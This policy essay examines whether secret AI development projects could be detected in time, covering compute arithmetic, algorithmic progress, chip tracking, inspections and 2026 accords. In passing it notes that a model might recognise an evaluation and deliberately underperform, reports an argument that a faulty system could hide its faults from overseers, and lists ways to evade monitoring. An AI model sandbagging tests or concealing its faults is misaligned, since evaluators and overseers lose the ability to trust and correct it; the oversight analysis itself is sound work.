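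Outsiders have a better chance of noticing if the spies use somebody else's model. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts and warned victims, according to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic could see the attacks because they ran through its service. If the group had run its own model or a downloaded open-weight one, only the victims could have noticed.

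Many uses of a secret system would give victims nothing to notice. Analysts on an isolated network could use it to read intercepted messages, search for software flaws to save for later, or design its successor, without it ever interacting with a market or anyone else's computer.

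## Would the warning come before the danger?

If an agency keeps its finished system on an isolated network, outsiders have nothing to notice, so they have to find the project while the system is still being developed. How much time they have depends on what makes the system dangerous.

Some dangers are absolute, meaning they depend only on what a system can do. A system that can guide an amateur through making a virus is dangerous even if OpenAI had a better one two years earlier. Other dangers are relative, meaning they depend on a lead over everyone else. A system that finds flaws in banks' software is most useful to an attacker while no one else's system can find the same flaws, because banks will start repairing them as soon as their own systems can. A state that wants to dominate its rivals with AI also has to be ahead of them. A secret project therefore has to overtake the public frontier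 to pose a relative danger, but it can pose an absolute one while still behind.

The absolute case normally comes with one warning, because public developers are likely to reach the ability first. Banks can then repair their software, and governments can stockpile vaccines, without knowing whether any secret project exists. But they won't learn from this warning who else will have the ability, or when.

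### What 10,000 chips can train

Under the assumptions used so far (an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the operator gets 40% of that), 10,000 chips running for 100 days perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and 100,000 chips perform ten times as much. The table compares this with some well-known models.

| Model | Estimated training total (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
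|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 months | 6 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 14 months | 6 weeks |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 5 months |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | About 10²⁷, an informal guess | 8 years | 10 months |

The first three totals are estimates by Epoch AI, which labels its GPT-4 estimate "low-precision" and its Claude Opus 4 estimate "speculative". When developers say too little about their hardware, Epoch often estimates the total from benchmark scores. For models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

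The companies haven't published totals for their closed 2026 models, and Epoch AI's list of very large models has no estimates for them. The guess for Mythos comes from a forum discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, and assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months using 8-bit arithmetic. This arithmetic is less precise but lets an H100 perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A secret project that also trained this way would need only half as many chips as the table implies.

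Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months, let alone eight years, are a poor choice, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would get a better model. In nine months, 10,000 chips perform just under 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI believes Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model to exceed that total, and it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. So without better methods, a site of this size can train a model on the scale of those from 2023 and 2024.

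More computing doesn't guarantee a better model, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that testers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which it describes as smaller models.

### What it takes to get ahead of everyone

A secret project that wants a lead has to overtake public developers that are still advancing. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that continues, a project that takes two years to build its site has to plan for about 25 times the computing that the leaders use today. Better methods help such a project less than they would help one aiming for a fixed level of capability, because the public developers use them too and also have unpublished methods of their own.

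Developers also need computing to try out many training methods on smaller models before the final run. At OpenAI, these experiments took more computing in 2024 than the final runs did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, such as 1 million to 2.5 million for DeepMind.

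A secret project has no customers to serve, so it could manage with less computing. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and running its products. To match the research half, a rival would have needed about 870,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 950 MW at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. At $26 million per megawatt, the cost of Meta's Ohio site, that much capacity would cost about $25 billion. This is more than Jane Street's trading revenue in 2024 and about a third of the US intelligence budget for that year. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025.

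A new site of this size would be hard for outsiders to miss. Data centres of about 1,000 MW take around two years to build, so the public could see the construction long before the first training run. Satellite searches start to fail when sites are as small as 10 MW, and this one would be almost a hundred times that size.

There are two ways around this. A secret project could rent the computing. The leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But the project would need about 5% of the world total, and a cloud company would know it had a customer that large. A government could also take over a company that already has the lead. Everyone would then know where the buildings are, but only insiders would know what the newest system can do. So the scale required in the relative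 case makes a project's existence easier to see, but not its capability.

### How fast the requirement falls

In the absolute case the target stands still, and better training methods keep bringing it closer. If the computing needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor r each year, a run like Grok 4's (14.5 times what 10,000 chips can do in 100 days) fits on 10,000 chips after

ln(14.5) / ln(r) years.

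The estimates of r vary enormously.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source of the rate | Fits on 10,000 chips after | Fits on 1,000 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, on models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median, on models from 2023 to 2025 | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
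| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average, same models | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |

In 2024, Ho and colleagues published the lowest rate, which is also the most cited. It covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one scale of ability and compares them with training totals and release dates. Its central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, but its results range from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

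The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the author draws a line through the models that reached it with less computing than any model before them. The median slope gives 16 times a year, and an average that weights the levels by the author's judgement gives 60. The author expects about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 200.

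The MIRI figures suit this question best because they measure how little compute a latecomer needs to reach a level others have already reached, and they include training done after pre-training. But they rest on three years of data and a benchmark index, and a small model can score well on familiar tests while doing worse at real work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions behind estimates like these could shift them almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. A secret project could download published data but would have to make or steal the rest.

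A small site may also gain less from algorithmic progress than the rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that pattern continues, a project with 10,000 chips will benefit less than one with 100,000, and the computing required will fall more slowly for a hidden project than for a public one.

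The same disagreement applies to how much a project could invent in secret. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the earlier estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. His limit for total computing is about 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s perform in under four days. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. The team reviewed past advances and ran its own small experiments.

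These findings are compatible, because Barnett counted innovations while the Chicago team looked at the biggest ones. A few people with one server could probably find many small improvements, but they would struggle to tell which still work in a large run. This matters most in the relative case, since a project that only has to reach last year's level can use methods that others have already tested and published.

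Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if r is 16 times a year, its level came within reach of a 10,000-chip site in mid-2026. If r is 6, that happens around January 2027, and if r is 3, near the end of 2027. If Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, took 10²⁷ FLOP, the dates are mid-2027, early 2028 and spring 2029. The Mythos figure is a shaky guess, but doubling it would delay these dates by only three to eight months, whereas the choice of r moves them by almost two years.

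### Starting from somebody else's model

A project in the absolute case may not need a large training run, because it can train an open-weight model further. This helps only if that model is already close to the dangerous level. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. The newer estimate is more than a year old and based on benchmark scores, so the lag in dangerous abilities could easily be longer.

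The extra training takes little compute. The strictest of the international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also ban adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model. At the usual 40% utilization, 100 H100s reach that limit in 29 days, and satellite searches can only find much larger sites.

Suppose a public developer reaches a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in October. By December, a secret project could have its own version, but so could criminals, hobbyists and dozens of other governments. A search for one secret project would therefore miss most of the problem. The useful warning is the public developer's result in January, which leaves nine months to act before the open-weight release.

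An open-weight model is much less help in the relative case, because it starts behind.

Finished models are also easy to store and run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has also been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Barnett argues that it may be impossible to prove that the owner of a dangerous model has deleted every copy. An outsider who wants to prevent the danger by closing a data centre has to act before the training run ends, because the finished model may soon be copied elsewhere.

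### Kokotajlo on building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, expects the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to keep it secret at first. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that a frontier ability is typically announced three to nine months after it first exists. He thinks the leaders of the first AGI project will wait longer than that, while the system automates their research and helps build more powerful successors.

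One reason he gives is that the leaders will fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and a government that shuts them down or slows them. The managers of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. They did tell a few congressional leaders in 1944, but mainly to get the money approved, which fits his point. Another reason is that fewer people would need to know about an AGI project than about earlier secret projects.

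Kokotajlo expects the leaders to tell the White House, even if their motives are bad. If the president knew nothing about the project, a whistleblower might alarm him enough to stop it. But if the leaders had already told him that the technology must be kept from China, he would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor and help hide the project.

He argues that secrecy would raise the risk as well as delay the warning, because only a few dozen people would judge whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. Some faults would do little harm because the staff could find and fix them, but others would lead the system to stop people from noticing them. One such fault could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its makers and has access to the company's computers,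 and he expects hurried development to produce at least a few. He thinks opening the work to outside researchers would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

He also worries that if the system did exactly what its owners wanted, a tiny group could use it to take over the government or, more modestly, to avoid being tried for reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He now believes that they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out even if the American public doesn't.

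If he is right, secrecy both delays notice and brings the danger closer. Nine months of silence could use up most of the warning time before any outsider notices. The claim that insiders can misjudge a warning has some support, because OpenAI staff saw several alarms in the weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The rest of his argument is a forecast, and the gap of three to nine months is his guess. The argument also fits an AI company working with the White House much better than a hedge fund. A fund that is two years behind the frontier has no lead to hide, although it could still be dangerous in the absolute case.

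### Revenue, customers and staff

Staying ahead in AI is expensive, and so far customers and investors have paid for it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company that hid its best model would have to raise similar sums with its older models while competitors sold newer ones to the same customers.

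*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives three reasons why companies still build in public. Founders like releasing things, investors want to see users and revenue, and a famous product attracts good staff. The paper predicts that hiring will matter less once AI systems do more of the work. Customers may be harder to replace if a model has to learn from its conversations with them. Kokotajlo concedes that AGI would be hard to hide if it had to be trained on millions of such conversations, but he doesn't expect that to be necessary in the next few years.

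One commenter on the post doubts that a secret lead would be worth much, because slightly worse models are often cheap and good enough. That seems right for writing emails or answering customers' questions, but not for espionage, where a slightly better system might find a flaw the defenders missed.

These costs make it implausible that a company would keep its AI development secret for several years. They are a much weaker reason to doubt the three to nine months of secrecy that Kokotajlo describes, since older products can bring in money for that long. A government agency doesn't need revenue, but it has the most trouble hiring. A trading firm has revenue and some of the necessary staff, but not enough of either to take the lead in AI.

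### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Kokotajlo's argument is most worrying if progress becomes sudden once AI systems do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that it could, through a loop of software improvements that may need no new chips.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose software efficiency doubles s times whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If AI systems do all the research and the rate of research grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/s − 1) times as long as the one before. With s = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If the first takes six months (an invented figure), ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take just over three years. With s = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer, and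 the same gain takes about twelve years.

Nobody has measured s well enough to choose between these. If researchers have to wait for large experiments, extra AI workers achieve less, which effectively lowers s. This is why the Chicago team thinks its findings make a software explosion less likely. Scher notes that studies disagree about how severe this bottleneck is, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much it already limits their research.

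The evidence from 2026 points to fast progress but not clearly to runaway progress. Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first models trained to reason step by step appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on real tasks from its office. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index, met the standard it expects of employees.

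However, the leading companies that build AI may be much better at using their own systems than an organisation that studies AI. Scher writes that humans remain important in AI research but expects that to change substantially within several years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A worse problem is that the index covers only models that outsiders can test. If a company's unreleased systems began to improve much faster, the index's trend would stay steady until the company released one. So the steady trend is fairly good evidence that no explosion was under way a year or so ago, but weak evidence that none is under way this month.

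### Two timelines

In both timelines below, an agency starts a secret project in January 2027 to build an ability that public developers already have. Building it takes 10²⁷ FLOP at that date. The agency begins a 100-day training run in September 2028, and the system becomes dangerous when the run ends in December. Outsiders need nine months to respond. The dates are invented, but the computing figures follow from the assumptions above.

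| | Requirement falls 3 times a year | Requirement falls 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed in September 2028 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Site | 46,000 chips and 46 MW, in a new building | 2,800 chips and 3 MW, in an existing building on a base |
| Who notices, and when | Analysts see the cooling equipment in November 2027 | An engineer reaches a legislative committee in October 2028 |
| Warning time | 13 months | 2 months |
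| Result | 4 months to spare | 7 months too late |

The two runs differ in how fast the computing needed falls each year, which determines whether the agency has to put up a building that outsiders can recognise. The danger arrives in the same month in both runs, but with the faster fall the agency doesn't need that building, so outsiders lose the early sign and have to wait for someone to talk.

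With these dates, the site would need fewer than 10,000 chips if the requirement falls by a factor of more than about 7.5 a year. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is a factor of 6 a year. At that rate, the agency would need about 15,000 chips, and analysts would be looking for a 15 MW building, only just above the size they can usually find.

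## What would further monitoring reveal, and at what cost?

In the second of those timelines, outsiders learn of the agency's 3 MW site only when an engineer speaks up. Researchers have proposed many ways to find such a project sooner. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten. Scher lists 28. Eight of those are for finding covert projects, and most of the rest are for monitoring organisations that have already declared themselves. Both papers deal with international agreements that no state has signed, but most of the methods could also work on a firm or agency inside one country.

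| Measure | What it mostly reveals | Who learns it first | Is it ready? | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, from factory to site | Existence | Whoever keeps the registry | Needs laws and inspectors more than technology | Old, smuggled or home-made chips |
| Location checks built into chips | Existence | Chipmaker or export regulator | Works for cooperative owners, but not yet secure against tampering | A stolen key |
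| Identity checks by cloud companies | Existence | Cloud company, then regulator | Yes, and partly in force for Chinese customers | Shell companies, or owning the chips |
| Power reporting | Existence, and some purpose with fast meters | Utility, then regulator | Yes for monthly totals | Generating power on site |
| Inspections | Existence and purpose | Inspectors | Yes, if the owner has to let them in | Undeclared sites |
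| Interviews | All three, if people tell the truth | Interviewers | Yes | A well-rehearsed lie |
| Outside evaluators | Capability | Evaluators and the owner | Some AI companies already use them | Showing them a weaker model |

### Following chips from the factory

A chip registry would work much like a register of cars. The factory would give each chip a number, the seller would record the buyer, and every later owner would report where the chip is. Inspectors would then visit some sites and check a sample of the chips. If 1% of a site's declared chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 declared chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

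The registry would reveal a big fund much more easily than a small agency project. A fund that bought 10,000 chips would appear in it within weeks, under its own name. The agency's 3 MW site needs about 2,800 H100s, or roughly one in 7,000 of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The registry is unlikely to be accurate to one chip in 7,000, especially for chips sold before it began, because people resell, scrap and smuggle them.

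Chips that could report their own location would save inspectors some visits. The most discussed method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server, in Singapore for example. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. A round trip to Shanghai, 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

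Anyone who extracts the key from the chip can put the key on a cheap computer in Singapore and send the chip to Shanghai. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem. The method also needs a connection to the outside world, which a classified network doesn't have.

Congress is close to requiring something like this. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to make sure that advanced AI chips sent abroad have location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted their chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress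 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

The requirement may be mild. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that under the March version of the act, the department could choose periodic audits instead of location signals and had up to a year to require anything. An owner who knows when an audit is coming can move the chips beforehand.

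The act also covers only chips that go abroad, so it wouldn't apply to those that a New York fund or an American agency keeps in the US. It could help the US government confirm that XTX's chips are still in Finland, but not find out what XTX does with them.

In March 2026 the chip industry's trade body called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the act. He says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the trade body, told him privately that they could do it but never put it in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The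 industry's claim therefore looks weak for owners who cooperate. Nobody has publicly tested whether the tracking would work against a state determined to fake a chip's location.

Chips could also be built to detect forbidden uses. The closest precedent, according to Wasil and colleagues, is a line of Nvidia graphics cards from 2021 that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That precedent isn't encouraging, because within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one card, and by May 2022 miners had software that bypassed it completely.

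### Customers, payments and power

A project that rents its chips would appear in a registry under the cloud company's name. To find the customer, governments could require cloud companies to check who the customer is and who controls it, as banks already do when someone opens an account. The cloud companies would then report unusually large orders.

The United States has begun to do this for one group of customers. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries such as China. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) adds that operators may also need a licence to serve these companies with chips they already have. To comply, operators have to find out where their customers are based. The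 rule could catch a Chinese fund that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but it doesn't cover American funds that use data centres in the United States.

If cloud companies had to report every customer with more than 10,000 chips, a fund could avoid being reported by renting 4,000 from each of three companies and training one model across all of them, with some loss of speed. Regulators could lower the threshold or add up the contracts, but the fund could make the total hard to see by using a separate shell company for each contract. A government agency's contractor is a real company, so it could pass an identity check without lying, and the cloud company still might not know which agency it worked for.

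Banks could flag large payments for AI hardware. American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and they did so about 4.6 million times in 2023. Wasil and colleagues describe a bribery scheme uncovered through one such report. But a bank would be unlikely to find a trading firm's payments for computers suspicious.

Utilities could report every customer with a large, steady load. This would help find sites, but it would give little evidence of what they are used for without the fast meters described earlier. An owner could avoid being reported by putting the computers inside a power plant, where their electricity would not pass through the grid's meters.

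### Going inside

Inspectors who can enter a building learn much more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspections could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. To find out what the chips are doing, it suggests compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job, inspectors check that the log is accurate, and the operator then shows that the chip time left over from the logged jobs is too little for a forbidden training run.

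An operator's account of how it used its compute would have to be very exact to rule out a large secret training run. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If the operator accounts for 90% of that, the remaining 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

Inspectors could check the log by rerunning parts of some jobs and comparing the results. This would require a computer that both sides trust, which rival states don't yet have. Inspectors could also attach devices to the owner's machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mostly by researchers at RAND, proposes sensors such as power meters, and taps on the cables between chips. According to the paper, owners would probably be able to get around both until engineers make substantial progress.

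A simpler idea is to limit the speed of the cables between chips. When chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to billions of parameters, whereas chips that run a finished model mostly send out text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups, which would be enough for text but not for efficient training. This would suit an operator who claims only to run finished models, but a trading firm that trains price models all day couldn't accept it.

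Interviews need no new technology. An inspector could ask ten engineers separately what the cluster was doing in March and compare their answers, though people with a well-rehearsed story might still deceive the inspector. Scher suggests adding polygraphs because even a weak signal might justify a closer look, though scientists haven't established that polygraphs work for screening staff.

The best evidence of capability comes from testing the system. The owner could give evaluators a weaker copy, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes secure hardware to confirm that they are testing the model the owner actually uses. Even then, a test shows only the minimum a model can do. If a model fails to design a dangerous virus, that may mean it can't, that the evaluators didn't ask in the right way, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

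Nobody can send inspectors or evaluators to a project they have never heard of. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Both are available now, while most of the technical methods need years of research and mainly help with sites that are already known.

### One more line on a fund's form

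Financial supervisors could learn a lot by adding one line to a form they already receive. For example, High-Flyer could have been required to report every year from 2021 how many AI chips it and its affiliates owned or rented, and the size of their largest training run.

| Year | AI chips | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 11,000 A100s | Perhaps 10²¹ FLOP (a guess, based on models with under a billion parameters) |
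| 2023 | Probably at least as many | About 8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2024 | Not publicly known | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The 2023 figure is for DeepSeek's first general language model, which had 67 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token.

Monitoring would have revealed the size of High-Flyer's largest run, whereas the firm had already published its number of chips. The largest run grew about 800-fold in two years, which is hard to explain by better price forecasts, so a supervisor would have had good reason to call the firm. If a fund had published nothing, the number of chips alone might have prompted the call two years earlier.

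The line would have left out DeepSeek, which High-Flyer set up as a separate company, unless it included the words "and its affiliates". It also wouldn't have shown whether a model was general or narrow, or what it could do. A firm that trained an open-weight model further on 100 chips would have reported a number that looked harmless. In the United States, firms that trade only their owners' money generally don't file Form PF, so the SEC would also have to add the line to brokers' reports.

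The line would also come too late in an ordinary filing. The biggest US hedge fund advisers file within 60 days after each quarter ends, and smaller ones within 120 days after the year ends. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 29 days on 10,000 H100s. If it began on 1 January 2027, the SEC would learn of it from a big adviser at the end of May, four months after training ended, and from a smaller one at the end of April 2028. Requiring firms to report such runs before starting them would solve this. The SEC has already set a short reporting deadline for other events. In 2023 it gave big hedge fund advisers 72 hours to report certain emergencies, such as sudden large losses.

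Filling in the line might take a fund an afternoon. Funds would worry more about leaks, with some reason. The SEC disclosed in 2017 that hackers had broken into its system for company filings in 2016 and might have traded on what they found. The information would stay with the supervisor, since Form PF is confidential. A supervisor who received a worrying number would need help from someone who could test the model.

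### When the state has to monitor itself

A government that runs a chip registry can leave its own chips out, or list them in a classified annex. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar conflict of interest. Its chair, Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies. One of its three vice chairs, Michael, heads research and engineering at the Pentagon, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If either man's staff were running a secret project, he might be one of the few people who knew.

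Four kinds of monitor could still look inside an agency.

| Monitor | What it could learn | Whom it could tell | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared legislators | Existence, cost and stated purpose | A few colleagues in closed session | Brief only a handful of them |
| Inspectors general | Existence, purpose, perhaps some test results | The agency's head and congressional committees | Halt the audit or dismiss the inspector |
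| A cleared technical evaluator | Capability | The agency, and Congress if the law says so | Refuse access |
| A rival state under a treaty | Existence and some purpose | Its own government | Hide the site or leave the treaty |

Legislators rarely have the expertise to judge a training run. Inspectors general have wider access, but the president can fire them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, including the Pentagon's.

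An agency's leaders can also learn of activities outside its charter by asking employees, but the public may not see the answers for decades. Scher cites James Schlesinger, who as CIA director in 1973 ordered all employees to report any such activities. The answers filled nearly 700 pages, which his successors kept secret. The *New York Times* reported some of the contents in December 1974, but the public didn't see most of the file until 2007.

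No technical evaluator for secret AI projects exists yet, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a good model for one. Congress created this independent board in 1988 to oversee safety at nuclear-weapons sites such as Los Alamos. Its cleared staff can enter classified buildings, and some work at the sites full-time. It can't give orders, but it publishes unclassified reports, and the energy secretary has to answer its recommendations. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order limiting the board's access, and Congress strengthened the board's rights the following year.

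A similar board for AI would fill the biggest gap by giving the legislators who are entitled to know about secret programmes advice from people able to test the systems. CAISI already has some of the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department. Congress would have to give it, or a new board, the right to enter an agency and report directly to the committees. The public might learn that a system had been tested and whether the agency had fixed any problems, but not what the system was for.

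A rival state has the strongest reason to look, and the president has no power to dismiss it. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but no country has ever used that power. Such inspections depend on both governments wanting them, and an AI treaty would have to start from nothing. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

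Even with a treaty, the rival's government would know much more than the public. Under New START, the two sides exchanged detailed data but published mainly totals.

### What companies and governments promised in 2026

Three sets of promises from September 2026 sound as if they might help. None covers a trading firm or an agency's own system.

Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Of the three, this would probably reveal the most, because the evaluators could see a model months before its release. There has been no public sign since October that the evaluators have started. They might need security clearances to see a version being built for an agency.

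In the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check those controls. They also agreed to hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to apply to the wider AI industry.

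On 3 December, US officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the AI accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors could notice that a company was secretly withholding a very capable model, but the published terms don't require them to tell the public.

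Another scheme, which the president ordered in June, lets the government examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It is also voluntary, and it doesn't cover models that a fund or agency never releases.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. American brokers already have such a body, FINRA, but the law requires most brokers to join it. A voluntary body of AI companies would have no authority over a hedge fund. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer have criticised the Super Intelligence Force itself. Trahan objects that Congress hasn't authorised it, and Gottheimer doubts it will produce concrete protections. The force's report to the president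 is due in February 2027.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. Just before the leaders' meeting of 18 and 19 November, neither government had publicly defined an incident or said who would answer a warning or what they would do about it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

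The channel could be useful after an accident. If an American agency's AI agents got into a Chinese power company by mistake, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the intrusion wasn't an attack. The call would also reveal the system, so the agency would have to weigh keeping it secret against the risk of retaliation. Neither side has promised to declare projects that haven't caused an incident.

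Such channels can also close when they are most needed. The two countries' defence departments held the first meeting of a separate group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing had suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

### Who bears the costs, and who objects

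AI researchers would face the closest scrutiny. Scher's list includes monitoring software on their work computers, secure rooms without personal devices, and sting operations in which officials pretend to recruit for an illegal project. He warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government that already watches its critics would gain a list of people who understand AI and a legal reason to read their messages. Scher still sees a need to study these measures because he works on preventing superintelligence, which he thinks could be catastrophic for humanity if it comes too early. Someone who thinks the danger is small or distant will find most of the measures excessive.

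*Verifying International Agreements on AI* tries to reduce the intrusion by considering only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That would include a fund with 10,000 chips and, barely, the agency's 3 MW site. It would exclude most universities and small companies, and anyone who uses 100 chips to train an open-weight model further. To cover them too, a government would have to monitor a great many laboratories, hospitals and ordinary firms.

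A complete registry of chips would also be a list of targets for spies and saboteurs. Location checks might reduce this risk by revealing only a chip's general area. Even that might reveal too much for an agency, because rivals could learn where to start looking.

Companies worry that inspectors will copy their code. Scher suggests having an AI system read the code and report only violations, so that no inspector sees the rest. The inspectors would then have to trust the AI system, which the company might be able to fool. Trading firms strongly opposed the 2015 proposal on source code, which would have allowed this kind of access.

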